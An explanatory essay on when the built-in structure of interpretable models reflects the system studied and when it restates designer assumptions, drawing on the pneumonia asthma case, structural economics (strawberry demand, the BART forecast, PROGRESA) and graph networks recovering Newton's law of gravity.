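# When an interpretable model's built-in structure reflects the system and when it restates the designer's assumptions

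## What it means for structure to be imposed or recovered

An interpretable model is a statistical or machine learning model whose workings people can follow. Researchers can train an opaque model and try to explain it afterwards, or build one that is interpretable by design, with readable parts such as a curve for a patient's age, a unit for a gene, or a term for the force between two planets. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes such designs as ranging from models simple enough to follow as a whole to deep networks with a few readable components.

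A readable part of a model may correspond to something real in the system the model describes, or it may only repeat what the designer wrote into the architecture. The difference matters most when someone intends to act on the model, as medical researchers did in the 1990s with predictions of who would die of pneumonia.

### The asthma term

The researchers wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of their methods produced if-then rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Left untreated, they would have been in more danger than most. The project's neural networks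 predicted deaths more accurately than the rules, but the team decided against using them on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, and fitted a generalised additive model. A model of this type gives every feature its own curve, reads a score off each curve and adds the scores up:

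log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + a few terms for pairs of features

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its "curve" has only two values. The value was lower for patients with asthma, which was the same pattern as before, but this time in a model that anyone could read.

People can make three different claims about that term. The *computation claim*, which is about the model alone, is that it predicts a lower risk when the patient has asthma. Reading the term is enough to confirm this. The *data claim*, which is about the records, is that patients with asthma died less often than their other features would suggest. This also seems to be true, since a rule learner, a logistic regression and an additive model all found it despite their different forms. The *causal claim* is that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, which is false.

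A variable is a causal factor if changing it, *with the rest left alone*, changes the outcome. The qualifying clause is needed because asthma could be said to have saved lives here by triggering intensive care. If the care is held fixed, the protection disappears. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, so reading the model could not have revealed this explanation. It came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same mechanism behind two other terms that lower the predicted risk, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, but they leave those cases open for further investigation.

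The proposed remedy for the asthma term is to delete it or have an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The redrawn term would be just as readable and closer to the truth about untreated patients, but it would come entirely from the expert, with no support from the records. Structure that a designer imposes can be correct, but it misleads readers who think it was learned from the data.

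### What readability guarantees

The best-known argument for interpretable design comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and concerns the computation claim. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that an after-the-fact explanation is a second model that imitates the first. It cannot agree with the original everywhere, or it would be the original. Even where the two agree, the second may get there by different means. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use no information about race beyond what age and criminal history already carry. A model that people can read directly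 leaves no such gap, because its explanation is the computation itself.

This seems right, but it settles neither the data claim nor the causal claim. An account of a model's computation can be faithful even when the model fits poorly. The age curve in the pneumonia model, for example, drops above 100, where there are very few patients, and Caruana and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Grote makes the related point that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new cases. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the readability of their models makes it "tempting to interpret them causally", although the models rest on correlation.

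Rudin argues that accurate, readable models often exist because a finite dataset usually permits a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a set that large will often contain a readable one. She does not argue that nature is simple. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This helps a court that needs a score, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what leads people to re-offend. If many models with different parts fit about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence for the parts of any one of them. Rudin adds that having so many models lets experts choose one that they find interpretable. The structure they see in that model therefore partly reflects their own preference.

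### Imposed, estimated and tested

It is more useful to ask which of a model's properties the data could have changed than whether the model is readable. Structure is imposed if it holds by construction, so that no data could have changed it. In the pneumonia model, this includes the presence of an asthma term, the rule that scores are added together, and the absence of any term that combines three features.

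The fitting procedure estimated other things within that form, such as the direction and size of the asthma effect and the shape of the age curve. These are recovered structure because they could have come out differently. But having an estimate is no evidence for the form that produced it, since a straight-line fit returns a slope whether or not the relationship is a straight line.

Stronger evidence comes from the study's tests that could have failed, such as the selection of pair terms. The procedure ranked the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 features by how well they accounted for what the single curves had missed. It then used cross-validation, which scores a model on patients held back from the fitting, to decide how many to keep, and kept ten. Caruana and colleagues' comparison with random forests, which can combine features in any way, tested the additive form. If deaths depended heavily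 on complicated combinations, the random forest should have scored higher. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, it scored 0.846 and the additive model with pairs scored 0.857. The margin is small, so this is mild support for the additive form.

Imposed and estimated structure can look identical on a graph. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because of the fitting procedure, though a reader might take this as a finding that risk doesn't vary within the normal range. No patients had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the hospitals had treated those rates as normal and entered a zero. The small jumps in the age curve at 67 and 86 are harder to interpret. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the earlier one reflects retirement and a change of health insurance. When they fitted smooth curves called splines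 instead, much of the fine detail vanished, because splines penalise abrupt changes. The spline model was also less accurate, which they take as a sign that the extra detail is probably genuine. They are less sure about the jump at 86, and suggest fitting the model to another sample to see whether it persists.

### Observational equivalence and identifiability

Sometimes more data of the same kind would not help to choose between two versions of a model. Suppose a shop's sales are modeled as y = a × b, where y is the number of items sold in an hour, a is the number of customers and b is the number of items each customer buys. If the till records y = 6, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit perfectly, but so do a = 1 and b = 6. If every hour looks the same, a thousand more hourly totals will not distinguish the two versions. They are observationally equivalent, meaning they fit all the available data equally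 well.

A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Here the product ab is identifiable but the factors a and b are not, even though the designer has labelled them "customers" and "items per customer". The shop can install a counter at the door to measure a, which then determines b. Alternatively, the designer can assume that there is one customer an hour, which gives b = 6. The arithmetic is valid in both cases, but in the second the value of b is a consequence of the designer's assumption, not a discovery about shoppers.

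The pneumonia model contains a harmless case of this. Adding 1 to every point of the age curve and subtracting 1 from both values of the asthma term leaves every prediction unchanged. Caruana and colleagues set the average of each term to zero, partly to make the model identifiable, so the zero line on each graph is their convention. The gap between patients with and without asthma does not depend on that convention. It does depend on which other features are in the model, as they note that adding or removing features would change the remaining curves.

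An intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what follows, instead of waiting for the variable to change by itself. If one extra customer is sent into the shop, sales rise to 9 if a was 2 and b was 3, but to 12 if a was 1 and b was 6, so the result distinguishes the two versions. Doubling the number of customers gives 12 in both versions, so it doesn't distinguish them. An intervention helps only when the rival models predict different results, which is worth checking before running the experiment.

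### What a name adds

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with the names in their programs. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes another of his examples. A program of the period might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program works exactly as before but looks much less knowledgeable. Yudkowsky adds that once all the names are gone, nobody could tell from the program whether it was about happiness or hamburgers.

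In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth applied the same test to models with a better reputation for interpretability. His example is a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on those words, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, both of which affect sleep, and through it the next day's work. If random strings replace the labels, the model keeps the same content but loses most of its apparent clarity. Wentworth argues that interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal parts to things outside it, and a label typed in by the designer doesn't make that connection.

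A commenter on the post thought the title was too strong because a model with five unlabelled parts is easier to figure out than one with five thousand. The objection is fair, but it concerns how hard the connection is to find, not whether a label supplies it.

The more serious reply is that some labels are grounded in data. The asthma column in the pneumonia data holds what was recorded about real patients, so somebody who lost the column's name could recover it from the medical files. Designers can extend this to parts inside a model by training them on labelled examples, as in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input before predicting the final answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a concept as a symbol together with the set of examples it applies to. Renaming "red" as "rubrum" (Latin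 for "red") is then sound because both words apply to the same objects, but renaming it "unum" ("one") is not. On this view, a part's name has content to the extent that the part responds to the right examples.

How closely a part trained on labels matches its named concept has to be measured. Barbiero and colleagues point out that agreement on the training examples does not guarantee agreement on new ones, and that checking every possible input is infeasible because even a ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ of them. A high score on new examples also does not show that the part responds *only* to the named concept. McDermott's objection therefore applies fully to parts that received a name and no examples, and less to parts trained on labels, depending on how well the training worked.

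### From the model to the world

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the traditional view that, for us to learn about the world from a fitted model, every element of the model should represent some element of the phenomenon. In its example, a researcher predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese and gets a slope of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. She can read the slope as the strength of an association between the two grades if the model predicts well and its assumptions hold, including that the relationship is linear. The correspondence between the model's elements and the phenomenon comes from the way she built the model, and the confidence interval is calculated on the assumption that this correspondence holds.

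A neural network fitted to all the available features cuts a researcher's squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights don't correspond to anything. Freiesleben and colleagues propose analyzing such a model as a whole. The researcher begins with a question about the phenomenon, checks whether the joint distribution of the data could answer it, uses the model to estimate the answer, and reports the uncertainty. They distinguish this from auditing, which aims only to find out how the model behaves. Even done properly, the procedure yields only associations, and a causal claim requires further assumptions. Some fields rely heavily on causal claims. In economics, for example, structural models are supposed to keep holding after a policy change.

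In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claims that different kinds of evidence can support. They write about the internals of language models, but the distinctions also apply to interpretable models. Suppose that some internal activity in a language model predicts whether it will refuse a request. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the activity, but not that the model uses the activity to decide. If researchers change the activity and refusals change, they have shown that the change has an effect under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request. It is harder still to establish what would have happened in a particular case under a change that nobody made, and doing so requires assumptions about what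 stays fixed. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They based this partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

Where the intervention takes place also matters. Setting the asthma term to zero changes the pneumonia model's predictions, which confirms a claim about what the model computes but provides no evidence about patients. Testing a claim about patients would require varying their care, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical. Many causal claims remain unresolved for similar reasons, regardless of the model's form.

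Checking the architecture itself takes less work. Joshi and colleagues warn that measures of interpretability can give high scores to structure no more meaningful than a random baseline. Automatic scores for how well a verbal description fits a feature, for example, can be high even for random structure. A randomised control guards against this by replacing the meaningful structure in a copy of the model with a random one of the same size and sparsity. For the pneumonia model, the copy could keep ten pair terms but choose the pairs at random from the 1,035. If the copy predicts just as well, the original's accuracy is no evidence for its particular structure, since any model with that number of connections might have done as well. If the copy does clearly worse, the particular structure contributes to the accuracy, although that alone would not show that each part does what its name suggests.

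## Structural models in economics and the forecasts that tested them

Economists can rarely experiment on a whole market, but governments regularly introduce taxes, subsidies and railways, and economists can then compare a model's predictions with what people do. Since the 1940s, economists have disagreed about how much theory a model needs to make such predictions, and about whether anyone should believe the theory.

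### Models meant to survive a change of policy

In economics, the equations of a structural model are meant to describe behaviour or mechanisms that persist when policy changes. A reduced-form model relates outcomes directly to the outside conditions that drive them and leaves out the behaviour in between. A structural model of the strawberry market, for example, would have one equation for how much buyers want at each price and another for how much growers offer. The reduced form would give the price and quantity sold as functions of the weather. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, complains that economists now use both terms loosely, with "structural" often meaning little more than "complicated".

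Much of the structural approach comes from the Cowles Commission, a research group that Alfred Cowles founded to bring mathematics and economics together. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the group with the idea of "policy invariant parameters", quantities that stay the same when the government changes the rules. Trygve Haavelmo, an economist whose work shaped the group's thinking, explained the idea in 1944 with the example of a car. Someone driving on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. That relation is good enough for driving on that road, but it may fail if part of the engine changes, and it doesn't explain how the car works. Haavelmo wanted economists to look for relations that would still hold after such changes.

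Tjalling Koopmans, a leading member of the group, made a related complaint in his 1947 review "Measurement Without Theory". The book he reviewed catalogued regularities in business cycles in great detail. Koopmans objected that without a theory of how consumers and firms behave, economists could not use these regularities to predict the effects of a new policy.

In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized the large models of national economies that economists had built in the Cowles tradition. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. Suppose every past tax cut lasted only a year, and households saved most of the money because they knew this. An equation fitted to those years could match them perfectly and still underestimate how much households would spend after a permanent cut. *Building a Structural Model* (2016) quotes Lucas's conclusion that "any change in policy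 will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Economists who accepted this began to model people's preferences and the available technology instead, hoping that these would change less with policy than spending habits do.

### Tracing out a demand curve

Suppose the strawberry market works as follows, where P is the price, Q is the quantity and z measures how sunny the season is. Sunshine makes strawberries cheaper to grow, so z is a cost shifter.

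demand: Q = 100 − 2P

supply: Q = 10 + P + z

An economist observes only the price and quantity at which the two curves cross. Setting demand equal to supply gives the reduced form:

P = 30 − z/3

Q = 40 + 2z/3

When z rises from 0 to 3, the price falls from 30 to 29 and sales rise from 40 to 42. Buyers take two more units when the price falls by one, so the economist gets a slope of −2, the true slope of demand. The method works because sunshine shifts the supply curve but not the demand curve. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

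If demand shifts and supply does not, the same kind of data will trace out the supply curve. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits Philip Wright with noticing this in 1915, when he pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve.

The reduced form is enough to predict the effect of the next sunny season, but not the effect of a new tax, because no past season had one. With the demand curve, the economist can replace P with P + 18 in it for a tax of 18 per unit on buyers, solve again, and predict that sales will fall from 40 to 28 when z is 0. Galiani and Pantano (2021) make the same distinction about working hours in *Structural Models*. Past changes in wages can show how hours respond to wages, but predicting the response to a complicated income tax that has never existed may require a full model of how people weigh income against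 leisure.

The slope of −2 depends on the assumption that sunshine has no direct effect on demand. This assumption is imposed, and it could easily be wrong, since people may want more strawberries in good weather. If each unit of z also raises demand by 0.5, the demand equation becomes Q = 100 − 2P + 0.5z, and the market settles at:

P = 30 − z/6

Q = 40 + 5z/6

Now a rise in z from 0 to 6 lowers the price by 1 and raises sales by 5. The same method returns a slope of −5, although buyers' response to price has not changed.

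These data cannot reveal the error. A market with the same supply curve but with demand Q = 190 − 5P, unaffected by weather, would produce the same price and quantity for every value of z. The two markets are observationally equivalent, but they would respond differently to the tax. At z = 0, sales would fall to 28 in the market with a demand slope of −2 and to 25 in the one with a slope of −5.

### Checking one instrument against another

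A second cost shifter allows a partial check. Let w measure how cheap fuel is for growers, in units chosen so that supply becomes Q = 10 + P + z + w. If fuel prices don't affect the demand for strawberries, changes in w will give a slope of −2, while changes in z give −5. Comparing the two slopes is called an over-identification test because the economist has more instruments than the estimate requires.

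If the two slopes differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the assumptions behind them is false, but the test does not show which. It could be the assumption about sunshine, the one about fuel, or the assumption that demand is a straight line with the same slope for everybody.

Agreement between two instruments' estimates is harder to interpret than disagreement. If a cost shifter raises demand by k for every unit it adds to supply, the estimated slope is −(2 + k)/(1 − k). This gives the true slope of −2 when k is 0, about −2.3 when k is 0.1, and −5 when k is 0.5. Cheap fuel might raise demand by leaving households with more money for strawberries. If k were 0.5 for both fuel and the other instrument, both estimates would be −5 and the test would not detect the bias, because it can detect only a difference between the two instruments' biases.

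Economists can also explain away conflicting estimates. Haile imagines a researcher who estimates the effect of price on quantity using the availability of substitute goods as an instrument and gets a positive slope. Another uses local manufacturing wages, gets a negative slope, and concludes that the effect depends on which prices are changing. Haile calls this "nonsense". There is no single effect of price on quantity, because buyers and sellers respond differently, and writing out the demand equation would show that substitutes belong in it. Local wages may be a bad instrument too, since they are also local buyers' incomes.

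### The dispute over assumptions

By the mid-1960s, according to Heckman, economists widely saw the Cowles programme as "an intellectual success but an empirical failure". Its models of whole economies needed many restrictions like the one that keeps sunshine out of the demand for strawberries. Christopher Sims later called these assumptions "incredible" because he thought few people had good reason to believe them. His alternative, the vector autoregression, predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables in the model. Heckman reports that vector autoregressions described national economies more accurately than the Cowles models had, but that critics found the estimates hard to interpret in economic terms.

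In 1986 Robert LaLonde tested economists' methods against an experiment that had randomly assigned people to job training, which provided a benchmark for the effect of training on earnings. He replaced the experiment's control group with people from ordinary surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have to do, and found that many standard methods failed to reproduce the benchmark. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that a "credibility revolution" had since improved the field. As Galiani and Pantano summarise it, economists had come to rely less on fully specified models and more on sources of variation that readers can inspect, such as experiments or events that resemble them.

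Defenders of structural models reply that the alternatives rest on assumptions too. Michael Keane made this argument in a paper, and John Rust, who also builds structural models, responded sympathetically in *Comments on "Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics"* (2010). Rust points out that many instrumental-variable studies assume a linear relationship. Many studies of treatments assume that nothing unrecorded affects both who receives the treatment and how they fare, an assumption Rust finds less plausible than many of those in structural models.

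This is a good reply to anyone who claims to work without assumptions, but some assumptions are still safer than others. An experimenter who assigns people at random knows how the assignment happened, while a modeller who assumes that people's expectations match the true probabilities is guessing. Rust concedes that this common assumption is hardly "innocuous (or even plausible)". Rust also accepts that, for most of the models economists care about, they can learn little about preferences from the data until they choose a mathematical form for those preferences. Part of what such a model seems to reveal about preferences therefore comes from that choice.

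The defenders' stronger argument is that only a model of the mechanism can predict the effects of an untried policy. Heckman complains that researchers who look for natural experiments mostly evaluate existing policies and regard the original Cowles goal as impossible. Todd and Wolpin (2003) note in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* that methods like those LaLonde tested typically need data on people who have already taken part in a programme, so they cannot forecast the effects of one that does not yet exist.

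Researchers can also use a model to decide what to look for in experimental data. Mexico's school subsidy programme, PROGRESA, brought cash into poor villages, and some people worried that shopkeepers would raise prices. Average prices did not differ significantly between villages with and without the programme. *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* (Attanasio and Blair, 2018) describes a later study that modelled how shopkeepers set discounts for larger purchases. The model predicted steeper discounts in villages that received the money, and the data showed them. Small quantities had become more expensive and large ones cheaper, which matters to families who can only afford to buy a little at a time.

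None of this shows that structural models usually predict well. Heckman, who defends the Cowles goal, calls their record "at best, mixed" and says that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters. Fit to past data is weak evidence for a model because, as Todd and Wolpin observe, economists often adjust a model's form until it fits. Rust proposes judging a model by whether it forecasts new data better than its competitors. Economists have been able to apply that standard in a few cases.

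### The BART forecast

In the early 1970s, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction around San Francisco. Planners usually forecast travel with gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), the economist Daniel McFadden recalls that these models could predict little about a new kind of transport. He decided to model individual commuters' choices instead, and to use BART as a test.

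The model gives each way of getting to work a score, which adds up its cost, its travel times and some facts about the commuter's household, each multiplied by a weight. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all available options

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) describes a version fitted to the choices 771 workers made before BART opened. Its weights implied that commuters disliked a minute of walking as much as losing about 2.4 minutes' pay. To forecast BART use, Train calculated the new system's travel times and costs and applied these weights to them.

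The result became a famous success. McFadden reports that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips, his team's forecast gave it 6.3%, and its actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But Train's paper contains two sets of predictions, and only the less accurate set covers every option. The table below combines the different ways of reaching the bus or the train.

| Share of commuters (%) | Predicted, all options | Actual, all options | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
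|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With every option included, the model predicted almost twice as many BART riders as there were. Most of the error was in the share of commuters who would walk to the station, which the model put at 7.5% when it was actually 0.6%. Train then removed this option, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it, to see how well the model did on the rest. All eight figures McFadden published in 2002 match this second set of results. The famous 6.3% therefore seems to come from a model fitted before BART opened, but with its worst prediction removed after the outcome was known.

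The model was still partly successful. It put the share of commuters who would drive to a BART station at 5.3%, and the actual share was 5.2%. ACCESS Magazine (2016) also reports that, before the trains ran, McFadden had projected about half as many riders as BART did. But the official forecast was a weak benchmark, since McFadden describes it as a loose use of gravity models mixed with "BART boosterism". Luck must also have contributed to the near-perfect match. Four people made up 0.63% of the sample, so it had about 635 workers, and a share of 6.2% represents about 39 of them. Sampling error alone could move that share by almost two percentage points in either direction.

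Train's search for the cause of the failure is more informative about the model than the headline figure. One possible cause was the formula's requirement that a new option draw commuters from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares. In a city where 75% of commuters drive and 25% take the bus, a new rail line that attracts 20% must take 15 percentage points from cars and 5 from buses, even if rail is much more like the bus than the car. Train fitted two other models without this restriction. The original had overestimated the use of public transport by 37%, and the alternatives overestimated it by 35% and 22%. The restriction may have contributed to the error, but it was not the main problem.

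Train then fitted the model to commuters surveyed after BART opened. People avoided walking to BART for reasons that the recorded times and costs did not capture, and data from before the opening could not have revealed this. The walking times to bus stops were also wrong, because planners had calculated them for a future network with more bus lines. McFadden later wrote that "we were right for the wrong reasons", but he gave a somewhat different explanation, that the team had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

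### Predicting a school subsidy from families who never received it

PROGRESA gave economists a cleaner test. From 1997 the programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. Evaluators randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and another 186 to serve as controls. Payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income, and most of the money depended on attendance.

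Todd and Wolpin tried to predict the subsidy's effect on school attendance using only families who had not received it: those in the control villages, and those in the other villages before payments began. Schools charged no fees, so data from these families could not directly show how attendance responds to the price of schooling. But a child at school cannot earn a full wage, and wages varied between families, so differences in lost wages could stand in for differences in price.

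Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a simplified model in which a family has one child and chooses between school and work. Let w be the wage the child could earn, a the average value that families place on attendance, measured in money, and e how much this family's value differs from that average. The family chooses school if a + e is greater than w. With a subsidy of b, it chooses school if a + e is greater than w − b. A subsidy therefore has the same effect as a wage cut of the same size, and economists can estimate the effect of wages without observing a subsidy.

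The idea also works when families' choices depend on their total income. Suppose that the parents earn 12,000 pesos a year, the child could earn 6,000, and the subsidy is 2,000. The family will have 14,000 pesos if the child goes to school and 18,000 if the child works. An untreated family has the same two choices if the parents earn 14,000 and the child could earn 4,000. If the two families care equally about schooling, what the untreated family does predicts how the first family will respond to the subsidy.

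In the full model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child should study, work or stay at home, taking account of the future. Todd and Wolpin needed a variable that affects children's wages but not how much parents value having them at home, and they used the distance from the village to a city. This is the same kind of assumption as leaving sunshine out of the demand for strawberries, and it could fail if parents near a city have different attitudes to their children's time. Todd and Wolpin note that the model's mathematical form would have been enough to produce estimates without the distance variable.

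They report that the predictions "track the experimental results closely". This is considerably better evidence than a good fit to the untreated families, because the estimation did not use the effects of the actual subsidy. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), the published version of the study, uses the same method of validation. However, Todd had already co-written a study of the programme's effects on enrolment before the forecast was made, so readers have to trust that this knowledge did not influence the choice of model.

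The model also overestimated wages in the untreated families, by about 10% for working boys and about 28% for working girls. Since wages stand in for the subsidy, the accuracy of the attendance forecasts is somewhat surprising. The wage errors may have had little effect on the decision to attend school, or other errors may have offset them.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, included families who had received the subsidy when they fitted their model. This let them estimate separate effects for a peso of subsidy and a peso of a child's wages. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model only to untreated families, so they had to assume that the two effects were equal. The effects might differ, for example if parents see the subsidy as meant for the child. Attanasio and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that control families kept children in school because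 they expected to join the programme later, but the evidence on this was mixed.

Data used to fit a model can no longer provide an independent test of it, so Galiani and Pantano recommend using some of the experimental variation for estimation and holding back the rest for validation.

Other forecasts have had mixed results. Todd and Wolpin describe a study of a firm that offered its older workers a bonus to retire. A structural model predicted departures better than a simpler statistical model did. In a study of young men's careers, a structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural one but blue-collar employment worse.

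### What a correct forecast supports

A forecast, like an intervention, can only distinguish between models that predict different results. A correct forecast of strawberry sales after the tax would favour one slope over the other, but a correct forecast of sales in the next sunny season would not.

Even then, a model can get the right total from the wrong parts. Suppose a third economist believes demand is Q = 70 − P and supply is Q = 2P − 20. This model gives the correct price of 30 and sales of 40 before the tax, and it correctly predicts sales of 28 after the tax. But it predicts that buyers will then pay 42, when they would really pay 36. Someone who checked only the quantity would accept a model that is wrong about both curves and about who bears most of the tax. Comparing more than one outcome helps catch such errors. BART's total share looked right in McFadden's figures, but the same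 figures overstated bus use and understated driving alone.

The PROGRESA result supports using variation in children's wages to predict the response to a subsidy, at least for payments of that size in similar villages. It is weaker evidence of why parents send their children to school. In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents value schooling for its own sake, while Attanasio and colleagues assume that families choose schooling to maximise the child's lifetime income. Attendance forecasts can help to choose between these explanations only if the two imply different attendance.

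Todd and Wolpin also used their model to estimate how many children families would have had if the subsidy had existed throughout their marriages. The experiment was too short to check this estimate, which depends on the model's assumptions about fertility no matter how accurately the model predicted school attendance.

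## Physics networks: a recovered law of gravity and a misattributed success

Anyone who has built a neural network can test one of its assumptions by removing it, retraining the network on the same data and seeing what changes. Economists rarely have this option, because governments seldom repeat a policy to check an assumption. Physics is a good field for such tests because researchers often know in advance which law the network should find. In one well-known case, a network trained on the motion of the planets yielded Newton's law of gravity. In another, a family of networks predicted motion unusually well, and researchers seem to have attributed their accuracy to the wrong assumption.

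### From orbits to a formula

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to recover both the law of gravity and the masses of the planets from the motion of bodies in the solar system. Their data gave the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. They trained their model on the first 30 years and held back the last three.

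Their model is a graph network, a neural network that works on a set of objects and the links between them. Here the objects are the 31 bodies and the links are the 465 pairs they form. Each body also has one adjustable number, its scalar, which stays the same throughout. The model predicts the accelerations at a given moment in four steps:

1. For each pair, a neural network takes the two scalars and the displacement between the bodies, and returns a force on one of them.
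2. The model assigns the other body an equal force in the opposite direction.
3. It adds up all the forces on each body.
4. It divides each body's total force by that body's scalar to get its acceleration.

The same neural network computes the force for every pair. Training adjusts this network and the scalars together until the predicted accelerations match the recorded ones.

This produces a force function, but one that consists of thousands of weights. Lemos and colleagues therefore applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They gave the search program 500 examples of the force function's inputs and outputs and let it combine the inputs by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tried more than a hundred million formulas and scored them by how much accuracy each gained for its extra complexity. The best was

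force = −G × M₁ × M₂ × displacement ÷ r³

where M₁ and M₂ are the two scalars, r is the distance and G is a constant. Since the displacement has length r, the strength of the force falls with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law.

### What the orbits could have contradicted

Much of Newton's physics was in the model before training began. The model divides force by a scalar to get acceleration, which is his second law, and makes forces equal and opposite, which is his third. It also assumes that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, and that only relative positions matter. Lemos and colleagues trained it on randomly rotated copies of the solar system, which pushes it towards a law that treats all directions alike. A force that does so and depends only on the displacement between two bodies must point along the line between them. The symbolic search also favoured short formulas.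 Lemos and colleagues say they could not have found the law without such assumptions.

The data could still have contradicted the rest: how the force changes with distance, how it depends on the two scalars, and the value of each scalar. Some evidence suggests that different data would have led to a different law. In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) had trained an earlier version of the model on simulated worlds. In one, gravity was inversely proportional to distance instead of distance squared, and symbolic regression found that law.

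The earlier version also shows why the division by a scalar matters. In its place, that version used a second neural network to convert the summed forces into changes in velocity. One resulting formula was (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r², a mixture of the horizontal and vertical parts of the true force. Any such mixture predicts the motion perfectly if the second network undoes it, so the data could not determine the force itself. When Cranmer and colleagues let the pair network pass on more numbers than a force needs, predictions became much worse for systems with more bodies than the training set. They suspect that the second network was doing part of the force calculation in these models.

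The solar system data came from NASA's Horizons service, which computes positions from orbits that astronomers have fitted to observations using the known physics of gravity. The data are not raw telescope readings, so the experiment is not new evidence for Newton's law. Lemos and colleagues present the experiment only as a check that their method can find a law when there is one.

The check could have failed. The graph network's accelerations were off by about 0.2% on average, and its simulated orbits strayed after several months. The formula was fitted to the network, not to the orbits, yet it predicted the three held-back years more accurately than the network did. This would be surprising if the formula were only a summary of the network's quirks. The choice of formula still depended partly on the preference for short ones, since two candidates of different lengths gave completely overlapping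 orbits. Lemos and colleagues recommend treating the output as a list of candidates for further experiments.

### Weighing the planets

Doubling every force and every scalar leaves all the accelerations unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as the one between customers and items per customer in the shop example. Lemos and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by fixing the Sun's scalar at 1, so the other scalars are masses in units of the Sun's mass. The choice of 1 is a convention, but the ratios between the scalars come from the data.

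The model can recover the masses from the data only because its design assumes Newton's third law, which is true in this case. If the Earth and the Moon pull on each other equally hard, and the Moon accelerates 81 times as much, the Earth must have 81 times the mass. Without the third law, the pair network could multiply its force by any number that the model later divides out, so the learned masses would be arbitrary.

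The scalars differed from the true masses by about 9.1% on average. The estimates were poor for Mercury and Venus, and for small moons such as Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid. This is because a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, which is why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. A body's mass can therefore be inferred from the orbits only through its pull on other bodies, and Mercury and Venus have no moons to pull on.

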